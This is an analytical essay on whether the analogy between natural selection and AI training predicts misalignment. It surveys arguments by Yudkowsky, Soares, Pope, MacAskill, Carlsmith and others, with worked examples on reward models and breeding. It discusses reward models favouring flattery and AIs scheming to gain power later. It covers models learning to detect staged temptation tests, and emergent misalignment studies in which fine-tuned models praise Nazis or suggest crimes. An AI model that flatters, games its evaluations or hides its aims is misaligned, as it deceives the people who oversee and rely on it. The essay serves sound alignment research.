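Simplicia, the optimist in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, agrees with Doomimir, the pessimist, that anyone who expects an AI to become good because they pressed a reward button when it did good things will be disappointed. But she thinks people can learn to predict what a training set-up will produce and choose the set-up accordingly. She argues that natural selection favored whatever helped genes spread. Many different drives would have done that, and the ones humans got depended on accidents of ancestral life.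 Developers can supply as much supervision as they like, and a program that has to match billions of particular inputs and outputs can vary much less.

Simplicia's other argument is about which of the remaining programs training will find. Researchers suspect that neural networks work on new inputs because far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones. If so, training is roughly like picking a random network from those that fit the data. She guesses that the simplest function that predicts web text is just a predictor of web text, rather than a schemer that predicts well for now to get easier text later.

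Doomimir accepts this kind of argument for arithmetic. If somebody found the shortest program that does a certain kind of sum correctly for all numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), he would expect it to work for larger numbers too. He doesn't think the same reasoning tells us anything about what an AI wants. He also points out that developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, and that current models seem good because developers optimised them to seem good to people.

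Simplicia answers that reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does, and that the penalty for straying becomes enormous for outputs the earlier model would almost never have produced. The formula supports her on bizarre behaviour. If the earlier model would give some answer once in a billion tries, then with *β* at 1, that answer's reward must be about 21 higher than the others' for it to become as common as all of them combined. But human writing is full of flattery, so the penalty does much less to prevent it.

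Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend a similar optimism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI models. They compare natural selection to training a learning algorithm that then trains a network, and they would not be surprised if that network's quirks were hard to predict from the goal of the outer process. Gradient descent works on the network itself, so they think it resembles learning in a human brain more than it resembles evolution. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that in this case, "You do get what you train for."

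S.K., who annotated a copy of the essay on LessWrong, objected that this fails at least for extramarital sex, which many people have in cultures that condemn it. The lending example has the same weakness. Medieval Christians learned that usury was a sin, but their bankers hid the interest in the exchange rates on bills of exchange. An upbringing may predict what people will call wrong much better than what they will do.

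Barnett and colleagues also dispute that models have alien motives. They think the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as flattery and antisemitism, looks distinctly human. One would expect this if human text gives models human concepts, and perhaps some human motives. Human motives would be only moderately comforting, though. S.K. remarks that if AIs have the same drives as people, aligning them could be no easier than it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism.

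Simplicia's argument from density applies unevenly to the stages of training. A 500-token example answer gives gradient descent 500 targets, while a rater's choice between two such answers gives it at most one bit of information. Pretraining supplies vastly more targets than either, but they are whatever people happened to write. So supervision is densest in pretraining, where the targets are furthest from what people want of an assistant, and much sparser in the later stages, where they are closer. The billions of inputs and outputs constrain what a model learns about how people write more tightly than they constrain its reasons for being helpful.

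### The red barn

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this freedom in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, a page of their book's online supplement. In their example, someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may end up caring about red barns, or it may instead like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from its owner. Most likely it ends up with many such preferences. All of them get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in an AI that was much smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

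A trainer can address much of this list by varying the supervision. If the trainer gives the AI a sprayer, smooth arm movements no longer get the barn painted. If the trainer sometimes asks for a grey barn, a liking for bright colours starts to lower the AI's marks.

It works less well for approval. The trainer can leave while the AI paints, but somebody has to look at the barn afterwards to grade it. A wish for good grades therefore fits every graded example, no matter how many or how varied the examples are. A wish to do the job properly fits equally well when the grader judges well, but only the wish for good grades fits when the grader makes a mistake.

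Animal breeders have run into a similar problem with an objective measure, the number of eggs laid. Doomimir mentions farmers who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive hens, because a hen could rank higher by bullying its neighbours into laying less. Simplicia replies that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted this. That may be true, but the breeder would have had to consider bullying as a way to rank higher.

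Barnett and colleagues consider this style of argument unfair. In their example, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Both motives would explain the cookies, but nobody takes the second seriously without specific evidence. They are right that listing possible motives doesn't show that the motives are equally likely. But we know from long experience why people bring cookies to work, whereas the two sides disagree about what motives trained networks usually have. A wish to please is also a much more plausible motive than a wish to poison, since raters are people and people like being pleased.

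In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern methods can only train for "nice surface behavior." They point out that an AI that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one. It's true that raters can grade only surface behavior. But training on that behavior may still change what is below the surface, and those changes may be related to the behavior. A person who practises patience for years may become patient, and we need experiments to find out whether something similar happens in a network.

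### A thousand comparisons

Human labels can distinguish a motive to help from a motive to please only when the two favor different answers. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 990 of them the more helpful answer is also the more pleasing one. In the other 10, one answer is more helpful and the other is more pleasing. For example, one points out a flaw in the user's business plan and the other admires the plan. The raters choose the pleasing answer in 7 of these 10 pairs.

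Consider two hypotheses about what the raters reward, helpfulness or pleasingness, and let each give its favoured answer a probability of 0.95. In the 990 pairs both hypotheses favour the same answer. They make the same prediction, so these pairs provide no evidence between them however the raters chose. In the other 10, "pleasing" gives the observed choices a probability of 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, and "helpful" gives them 0.05⁷ × 0.95³. The ratio is

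(0.95 / 0.05)⁷⁻³ = 19⁴ = 130,321

The comparisons therefore favour "pleasing" by about 130,000 to 1, although the raters chose the helpful answer in nearly every pair they saw. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "helpful" would now favour "pleasing" by about 130 to 1.

The ratio depends heavily on the 0.95. With 0.75 it would be 3⁴, or 81. Ten pairs are also a small sample, and raters with no leaning would choose the pleasing answer at least seven times in about 17 percent of such samples. More pairs would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't remove a real leaning. If raters chose the pleasing answer in 70 out of 100 such pairs, the ratio would be 19⁴⁰, a number with 52 digits. Harms makes the same distinction between noise from too little data and bias in how people collect it. He adds that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own judgments, it would have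 learned to argue for slavery.

A mixed hypothesis fits the choices better than either of the pure ones. One such hypothesis is that raters pick the more pleasing answer 70 percent of the time when the two qualities conflict, and otherwise pick the answer that has both 95 percent of the time. This makes the 10 choices 25 times as likely as "pleasing" alone does. It is also close to what a reward model would learn. A very simple reward model might award *h* points to the more helpful answer and *p* points to the more pleasing one. If raters chose the answer with both qualities in 95 percent of the 990 pairs, matching them requires *h* + *p* = ln 19, or 2.94. The 990 pairs determine only this sum. The 10 conflicting pairs determine the difference, because matching 7 choices out of 10 requires *p* − *h* = ln(7/3), or 0.85. The solution is *h* = 1.05 and *p* = 1.90.

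A model that cared only about pleasing people would still give the more helpful answer in 99 percent of such cases. In the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* similarly warns against concluding that an AI is 95 percent nice because it acts nice 95 percent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the point about conflicting pairs. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the learned reward favour one group over the other. The direction depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices across these pairs, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs, but in the tenth, where the falsehood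 is blatant, they prefer the correction by 99 to 1. Nine times ln(1.5) is 3.6, and ln(1/99) is −4.6. The total is negative, so the reward favours correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added hints of a wrong belief, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, picking from more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. So these reward models favoured the truth in most cases, which the pessimists should acknowledge, but encouraged the user's mistake in a large minority.

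Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from raters who share the mistake. If so, it should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in the raters' own state. Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and someone must first notice that agreement is the proxy to look for.

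### When the labels leave it open

Without the 10 conflicting pairs, the labels would give no evidence about whether raters preferred helpfulness or pleasingness. In the simple reward model, any division of the 2.94 points between the two qualities would fit equally well, and the one gradient descent reached would depend on the network. Suppose both weights start at zero and the network's internal signal for pleasingness is twice as strong as its signal for helpfulness. The weight on pleasingness then grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as many points. Pleasingness ends up with four fifths of the points (2.36, against 0.59 for helpfulness), even though no rater expressed that preference.

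*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models that various developers had built on Llama or Gemma, the open-weight language models from Meta and Google. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons. Across 27 versions of that question, reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed across another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing ever. The original language models showed the same difference before anyone had trained them on preferences.

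They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both still differed from reward models built on a third family, Qwen.

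Single words are a crude measure of values. But comparisons of chatbot answers probably contain little about whether love is better than freedom, so the experiment is a fair test of what happens when labels barely cover a question. In this case, the model's answer came largely from pretraining.

This gives optimists some encouragement, because people value both love and freedom, and both preferences came from text written mostly by people. If human text determines a model's defaults in cases the labels don't cover, those defaults may usually be recognisable and often decent. But the Gemma and Llama results also show that developers have little control over those defaults, since nobody seems to have decided that one model should prefer love and the other freedom.

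In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, the blogger simonskade thinks that starting from human reasoning probably helps a lot to make current models nice, but that it may matter less as developers add more reinforcement learning. Simplicia's confidence also depends on models being trained mostly by pretraining, with only a little reinforcement learning. Harms notes that human feedback accounts for little of the computing power used in training today, and that most of it goes to pretraining, feedback from other AIs and tasks that a computer can check.

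### How direct the supervision is

Bentham's Bulldog is right about behaviour, which training can correct more directly than natural selection could. Developers compute the error from the model's output and adjust every weight that contributed to it. Natural selection could only alter genes and had nothing comparable. Supervision of behaviour is about as direct as it could be with example answers, but less direct with comparisons, where it depends on a rater's judgment and then on a reward model's estimate of that judgment.

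Aims are different, because nobody grades them. Two models that give the same answers for different reasons have the same loss. Training still affects their aims, but only by strengthening whichever concept or proxy each model was already using.

The sixth premise of Pope's argument, that gradient descent acts on the network that does the thinking, is true but doesn't establish his conclusion. It would if models already tended to act on the right concept when post-training began, or if training included enough cases where the wrong motive leads to a worse answer and the raters notice.

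## Whether designers can train against temptations that do not exist yet

Natural selection could not act against a taste for sucralose, because sucralose did not exist for nearly all of human history. AI developers, by contrast, can think of a temptation before their model meets it, build a practice version and penalise the model for giving in. Critics of the evolution analogy often raise this difference alongside the missing-concept argument, but it doesn't depend on that argument.

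Foresight could also help separate a wish to help people from a wish to please them, because a developer can train the model on situations where the two conflict.

### Not rewarding the ice cream

In Pope's version, a child tries ice cream, which triggers the brain's inherited reward for sugar, fat and salt, and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. Food companies notice that people pay for such foods, so the companies make more of them. Pope points out that the preference for ice cream would not form without the reward that follows eating. The lesson he draws for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

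Pope doesn't say this is easy, since the reward often comes from a reward model that its makers don't fully understand. He objects to Yudkowsky's suggestion that the problem may call for a different way of building AI. He thinks ordinary reinforcement learning theory explains the human taste for ice cream, and that developers can look for a remedy there too.

One commenter asked what part of a human could notice that ice cream shouldn't be rewarded and override the reward signal, and how that part could have been trained. In AI training, the developer can override the signal, but only if they recognise the model's equivalent of ice cream when it appears.

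If developers stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it, it receives no reward afterwards and can't acquire a new taste in the way Pope describes, though it can still apply an old one. Someone who has always liked sweet things may well pick a drink labelled "sweet, no calories" before ever tasting sucralose. Withholding the reward for drinking it would come too late to affect that first choice. To prevent that choice, a trainer would have needed to offer some other form of sweetness without nourishment earlier and withhold the reward then.

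### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher William MacAskill made a broader case in a short review of the book on X. He accepts that the analogy gives a lay reader the gist of AI training, and that it shows a trained system won't automatically do what its makers wanted in unfamiliar situations. He thinks it is a bad guide to how hard the problem is. Natural selection wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense, to make creatures that would pursue fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can also

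- watch a model in a very wide range of situations, including ones they choose because they expect it to fail;
- shape an individual mind throughout its training, where natural selection could only pick among randomly varying genomes;
- use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what goes on inside a network;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection rewarded intensely.

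If selection favoured ambition in our ancestors, then human history may lead us to overestimate how ambitious a trained mind will be. Harms doubts that AI training is so different from natural selection. In most training tasks, a model that loses access to computing time or other resources is less likely to succeed, so training may reward holding on to them even though no developer intends it.

Bentham's Bulldog goes further than MacAskill. He thinks that if evolution had selected harder for fitness in less familiar environments, humans would have come to want fitness. He compares AI training to feeding a rat whenever it does one thing and shocking it whenever it does another, and he expects behaviour that developers punish heavily to mostly disappear. He thinks methods roughly like today's have about a 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment.

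The rat example is less reassuring than it looks because rats readily learn where and when a punishment applies. A shock that always comes in the same cage may teach the rat to be careful only in that cage.

### Breeding for friendliness

People who stress foresight often compare AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection, because a breeder has a purpose and chooses the conditions. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, imagined breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He thinks these traits would quite likely hold across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

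Nobody has tried this, but a LessWrong post argues that training AI is comparable to breeding animals, and gives dogs as an example. Dogs have lived alongside humans for about ten thousand years. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression. According to the post, gradient descent is a better tool than breeding, partly because breeders have to wait for useful mutations.

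Its author also sees a limit to the reassurance, because a superintelligent dog might care less about people than about having good owners, and could replace humanity with creatures that were better owners than we are. The history of dogs doesn't test this, because no dog has been able to make its own owner. Without that ability, a dog that cares about people behaves the same way as one that wants an ideal owner.

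### Hens and beetles

Livestock breeding is a harder test, because it includes failures that breeders later understood. The earlier example of the bullying hens is based on a real case. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop peck and cannibalise the others, so breeding from them can lower the total number of eggs.

For example, suppose a bully in a cage of nine lays 10 more eggs a year than an average hen but makes each of its eight cage-mates lay 2 fewer. The cage's total falls by 6 eggs (8 × 2 − 10). Breeders will therefore keep the bully's genes if they rank individual hens but discard them if they rank whole cages.

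*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how the geneticist William Muir housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family according to how the group did. Mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone and had nobody to peck them. That comparison can't by itself rule out that something other than breeding improved life in the group cages, because the unselected hens weren't kept in groups. But a fall that large in four generations is strong evidence that the method worked.

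In a similar earlier experiment, Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected whole groups for larger populations or, in other lines, for smaller ones. Both kinds of group selection worked, but selection on individual beetles did not. The same review reports that leaf area in the small weed *Arabidopsis* also responded to selection on groups but not on individuals. The likely reason is that genes that helped their carrier tended to harm its neighbours.

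These experiments support Christiano on the power of deliberate selection. Wade could push population size up or down, and Muir undid a serious side effect within a few generations. The experiments are mixed evidence on whether a careful breeder would have predicted the bullying. Breeders did work out what was wrong, but for years the standard methods for choosing breeding animals assumed that one animal's performance didn't depend on its neighbours. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that geneticists had to define a new trait, an animal's effect on the animals around it, before they could account for it in selection.

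Other side effects were just as hard to predict. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that breeding pigs for fast lean growth made them more fearful, more excitable and more likely to suffer from a stress syndrome. It also changed their muscles in ways that spoiled some of the meat. Some side effects were welcome. In one study, selecting poultry for their weight when young made them less aggressive, and in another, hens that converted feed into eggs efficiently were calmer than inefficient hens. Selecting for one trait regularly changes others, and breeders often find out which ones by observing the animals.

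For livestock, discovering a problem afterwards is usually good enough. Dead hens are easy to count, and a bad generation costs the farmer money. A hen also cannot work out that a breeder is watching and behave well for that reason.

### The uploaded accountant

Harms agrees that designers' foresight is an important difference from evolution and sees some hope in it. But he thinks selection failed to make people want fitness because it couldn't prepare them for condoms, and he finds it far from obvious that developers will prepare AIs for technologies nobody has invented. He also doesn't see the leading companies doing this kind of training with much care.

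Harms imagines a person whose mind is copied into a computer and who then edits their own motives to have endless enthusiasm for accounting. This being remembers eating meals and going for walks, but now it only wants to pile up money by doing accounts. Harms leaves open whether its existence would be good or bad. He argues that almost none of a language model's training deals with such a being, just as our ancestors never encountered condoms.

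The accountant could become a substitute, as sucralose is for sugar. Suppose an AI learned from ordinary customers to want people's requests fulfilled. Uploaded accountants would be cheap to run, and their requests would be easy to fulfil and never change. The AI might satisfy its desire better by serving a data centre full of them than by serving eight billion people with complicated lives.

Human writing covers this case a little. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man who lives as a computer copy rewrites his own passions and becomes absorbed in making table legs. If a model is trained on enough text, that text may well include the story or discussions of it, so the idea need not be new to the model in the way that condoms were new to humans. But predicting a novel's words doesn't give a model practice in deciding what to do about such a person. Harms's claim is much stronger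 for that kind of practice than for text.

He asks whether varied enough training could make a model handle cases like this correctly without ever practising them, and he answers "Maybe." That seems fair. People often apply old principles to new technology, and most recognised identity theft as theft. They have agreed less on what to think about new kinds of beings, such as frozen embryos.

### Faults that appear late

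Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, objects that MacAskill attacks an argument the book doesn't make. On MacAskill's reading, the book infers from sucralose and birth control that a superintelligence will have goals its makers could not predict and would not want. Gillen thinks the analogy has a smaller job, which is to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book then needs further premises:

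1. Some of the complications are hard to detect, and some are hard to fix.
2. Some affect behaviour only after the AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning.
3. Some appear only after it has reflected on its own preferences and corrected them.
4. Some appear only once AIs have built other AIs.

The book needs these to conclude that developers can't realistically remove every complication. It even says that if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions, its claim would be the weaker one that everyone dies if a fool builds it. Gillen concludes that MacAskill's list of advantages doesn't engage with the argument directly. At most, MacAskill is saying that developers have ways to detect and fix complications, and Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of existing models shows that current techniques do neither well enough.

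A commenter called this an isolated demand for rigour, since the book is a popular one, very few readers would interpret it as Gillen did, and it never carefully distinguishes a single training run from the whole process of training, testing and adjusting. Gillen said he had offered his reading as an honest guess about what MacAskill had missed.

Gillen is probably right about the structure of the argument, but that makes MacAskill's list more relevant. If the conclusion depends on faults being hard to detect and fix, a critic should bring up wide testing and interpretability tools. The list is weakest against faults that appear late, which the hens did not have. A developer can run a model through a million situations before release without seeing how it behaves after years of reflection, or what goals its successors' successors will have.

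In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. But he thinks there are plenty of shallow patches that look convincing and fail under pressure. For example, he describes researchers who painstakingly train a model to stay within its rules, only for the rules to fail when users switch to Portuguese. Such a failure is easy to repair once somebody has seen it. It also suggests that the training had tied the rule partly to English phrasing, a proxy nobody had chosen.

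MacAskill answered that none of this shows that AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely. If the book's claim is that present work is insufficient, he asked how anyone can be so confident, given that researchers may have extra time and help from capable AIs. The evidence from breeding doesn't justify that confidence either, since Muir's hens show that people can correct a bad selection target after noticing its effects. The evidence does support a worry about faults that nobody notices until they are hard to correct.

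### Imagined, staged and judged

To train a model against a temptation in advance, a developer has to imagine it, stage it so that the model treats it as real, and judge the model's response correctly. Human data help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

Human writing helps designers most with imagining future temptations. Novels, court records and histories describe many ways people have been tempted, including by things that don't exist, and a language model can turn them into new scenarios faster than any team of writers. These scenarios will probably miss options that no person has thought of. A system much cleverer than its makers would be good at finding those options, just as chemists found sweeteners that no forager could have imagined.

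Staging such temptations is harder. Pessimists worry about the change from a model with few options to one with many, and a commenter on Gillen's post doubted that anybody could test for it. Designers could hand over power gradually, but the model could wait until it had the rest before misusing any. They could also try to convince the model that it already has the power. The commenter compares this to testing what a man would do as emperor of the galaxy, because no sane person would believe the scenario.

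Bentham's Bulldog proposes traps in which a model wrongly thinks it has access to the real world. Harms replies that AIs become harder to fool as they become smarter, though he bases this on general considerations, not measurements. If he is right, training a model on traps it sees through is little better than training it to say that it would never hurt anyone.

Suppose a model gives in to temptation whenever it thinks the situation is real, and recognises 99 staged temptations out of 100. In 10,000 staged trials, it will miss about 100, give in, and be penalised. It could learn from those penalties to resist temptation, but it could equally learn to look harder for signs of a test, since either change would have avoided them. Human text helps developers write realistic scenarios, but it also contains many descriptions of how people test AI models, which could help a model recognise the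 tests.

Human judgments are the natural source for the remaining task, and they may be good enough for familiar temptations. Most people can tell that an assistant shouldn't steal from a customer. They are less reliable when they can't see what matters. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the example of tigers, which hunt by stealth but are bright orange. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so hunting put little pressure on tigers to become less orange. Similarly, when raters can't tell good conduct from bad, their ratings put little pressure on a model to behave well. The uploaded accountant presents a more basic difficulty, because people would disagree about the right response even if they could see everything.

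Harms has suggested a way to test how far such training generalizes. Developers would put a finished model in entirely new environments that they expect to be difficult and strange, but where they can check the answer, and would start from scratch if it failed. Passing would be real evidence that a model trained to resist some temptations also resists others. It would be weaker evidence about temptations the developers couldn't have thought of, because the people who design the final test can imagine much the same things as the people who designed the training.

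## Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Pretraining gives models concepts of what people value, but Pope's argument also requires those concepts to motivate what the models do. A person can know what someone values without caring about it. A con man courting a widow, for example, may understand her better than her friends do. He knows that she misses her husband and worries about money, and he can predict which story will make her write a cheque.

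A model might do four different things with a concept such as a user's wellbeing:

- *Represent it.* The model contains a pattern that stands for wellbeing and that it can use, whether or not the pattern guides its choices. Such a pattern is called a representation.
- *Predict with it.* The model uses the pattern to work out what people will do or write.
- *Choose with it.* The pattern affects the model's own actions, at least in situations like those in training.
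- *Value it.* The model goes on acting for the sake of people's wellbeing where training gave no guidance, for instance when it has options that no trainer ever staged.

The trickster does everything on this list except value the widow's wellbeing. He even takes it into account when choosing some of his actions. For example, he pays her a small "dividend" in the first month to make her feel secure. Anyone who watched only that month would think he cared about her.

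The missing-concept argument establishes that a model trained on human data can represent what people value. Pretraining also makes the model use what it knows about people, because it can't predict human writing well otherwise, and post-training rewards choices that people approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, since their claim is about what a model will value. Soares adds in *humans aren't fitness maximizers* that niceness is not "particularly canonical", which seems to mean that other kinds of minds wouldn't arrive at it on their own. If so, a model won't come to value people's wellbeing just by getting smarter, and training has to produce the motive.

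Language models differ from the trickster in a way that helps the optimists. His predictions about the widow never become her actions. A language model answers a user by predicting, token by token, what the assistant in the conversation would write next, so if it predicts that the assistant would tell the truth, it thereby tells the truth. Prediction and choice are therefore much closer together in a language model than in a person. But a model can also act as a bad character by predicting what that character would write, and its training data includes many tricksters.

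### Which came first

The optimists can also point out that humans had their drives long before they had the concept of fitness, whereas post-training works on a language model that already has human concepts.

A small calculation shows why the order could matter. Suppose a learner has to give a score of 1 to anything worth eating. The score is the sum of two weights, one that counts if the food is sweet and one that counts if the learner judges it nourishing. Every food in training is both sweet and nourishing, and each round of training raises every available weight by a tenth of the remaining error. If the learner starts with only a sense of taste, the weight on sweetness rises towards 1. If it later acquires a concept of nourishment, that concept gets almost no weight, because there is hardly any error left to correct.

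| What the learner has when training starts | Weight on sweetness | Weight on nourishment | Score for sucralose | Score for plain porridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste only (the concept arrives later) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Taste and concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rats behave rather like the learner that starts with taste alone. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then added a light to the noise, and found that they learned very little about the light as a signal of the shock.

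Genes don't do gradient descent, so the calculation only illustrates how the concept of fitness came too late for humans. Language models resemble the learner that has both taste and concept. When post-training begins, they already have a concept of helpfulness, but they also have concepts of flattery, approval and a good grade, and any of these can take a share of the weight. The order of training therefore gives the right concept a chance to shape what the model values, which it never had in humans, but doesn't prevent the proxies from shaping it too.

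In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will perform well in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) similarly argues that by the time a model understands its own situation, it has the concepts to represent any goal that training might give it. But he also warns that a model that starts with so much knowledge may soon recognise that it is in training, which would leave its trainers little time to shape its goals first. Our ancestors couldn't play along with natural selection, because they didn't know about it.

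The argument from order also assumes that the order in which a network learns things affects the finished network. Carlsmith discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues in 2020 that cast some doubt on this. In some settings, training gave roughly the same result as picking networks at random until one fitted the data. If that were true in general, only the data the network finally had to fit would matter, not what it learned first. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence and guesses that the path training takes does matter. What natural selection produces seems to depend heavily on what evolved earlier, and the difficulty of evolving a wheel may be an example.

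### Selection among people who understand it

Carlsmith has a thought experiment about what happens when a creature finally does grasp the target. Freeze human technology at its present level and let natural selection go on working on people for a vastly longer time. These people know exactly what selection favours. Carlsmith asks which of three kinds would come to dominate:

- people who value the spread of their genes for its own sake;
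- people who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, and don't aim at fitness itself;
- people with some other long-term aim, who spread their genes in order to have more power to pursue it.

A sect that wants to cover the earth with temples might tell every couple to have twelve children so that there would be enough builders. A biologist who counted grandchildren couldn't tell the sect from a community that loved large families. But if someone invented a machine that built temples, the sect might stop having children, while the other community would continue.

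Someone who understands the target may therefore value it, value a close proxy, or pursue it as a means to something else. Carlsmith has no firm view on which kind of people would prevail. He thinks humans today are closest to those who value a proxy, although our proxies are poor and most people could easily have more descendants than they do. Since people already care about children and the family line, selection might not have to change much to make them want descendants above all. But he also finds it plausible that ideological groups with long-term plans would eventually dominate, and several of the groups that have come closest to maximising their numbers have been somewhat like this.

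He also lists ways the comparison could mislead. Selection acts on genomes, culture changes people as well, and nothing in human life corresponds clearly to an AI's chance of escaping its trainers. The comparison would be closer if selection acted directly on whole brains that already contained all the relevant concepts, which is roughly the situation Pope describes for AI.

If a model understands its training but doesn't yet have a motive that earns the highest reward, gradient descent might push it towards the nearest motive that does. Carlsmith worries that a very wide range of long-term aims would lead a model to play along with training, whereas the motives that developers want are much more specific. He compares this to a man who lives within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. If they are all scattered at random, the nearest has a 100 in 110, or 91 percent,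 chance of being Chinese. But Carlsmith notes that the argument weakens if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same neighbourhood. If they were all on a single spot, the chance would fall to 1 in 11, or 9 percent. The long-term aims that worry Carlsmith might cluster in this way, because a model that cares only about its current task would need a longer time horizon to acquire any of them.

Other considerations also favour the motives developers want. Before the model understands its situation, training has probably pushed it towards something near the intended goal, such as a slightly wrong idea of honesty, and correcting that idea may take only a small change. If the model's motives are a mix of habits that all concern the present task, redirecting them towards gaining power in the long term would take a larger change. Gradient descent also moves in small steps that each have to improve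 the score, and a partly formed plan to gain power may not improve it. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans would scheme if developers trained it with the basic methods of 2023.

Carlsmith returned to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He grants that alien motives would be a real problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI, and he worries less about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. A model that reliably did what people asked, and had no grand plans, could therefore be safe without valuing everything that people value.

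### Insecure code and the toxic persona

Nobody can run Carlsmith's experiment on people, but researchers have run many smaller ones on models that already contain human concepts. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Each answer contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

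*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a control group trained on secure code showed no such effect. In the original tests, neither did a control group trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code whether or not the user had asked for it, but the two sets of examples suggested different kinds of assistant. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, which isn't true of somebody who supplies them to a teacher on request.

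Harms pointed out that the loss formula has no term for the reason behind an answer, but this experiment suggests that reasons can still affect training through the context. Training seems to have strengthened the kind of character that would most naturally give those answers, and the model then showed that character in other situations.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that character inside the model. They work at OpenAI, so they had access to GPT-4o's internal activity. They first showed that the effect wasn't specific to insecure code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. All the copies became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad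 car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a few active features from a very long list (2.1 million in this case). Their search had three steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
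2. They added each of these artificially to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned. They also subtracted features from the misaligned copies to see whether the copies improved.
3. They read the texts that activated the ten most effective features.

The most effective feature responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed the bad behaviour in the misaligned copies. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm and satire. Because changing the feature changed what the model did, the experiment shows that the model used a character from human writing to choose its answers, as well as representing it.

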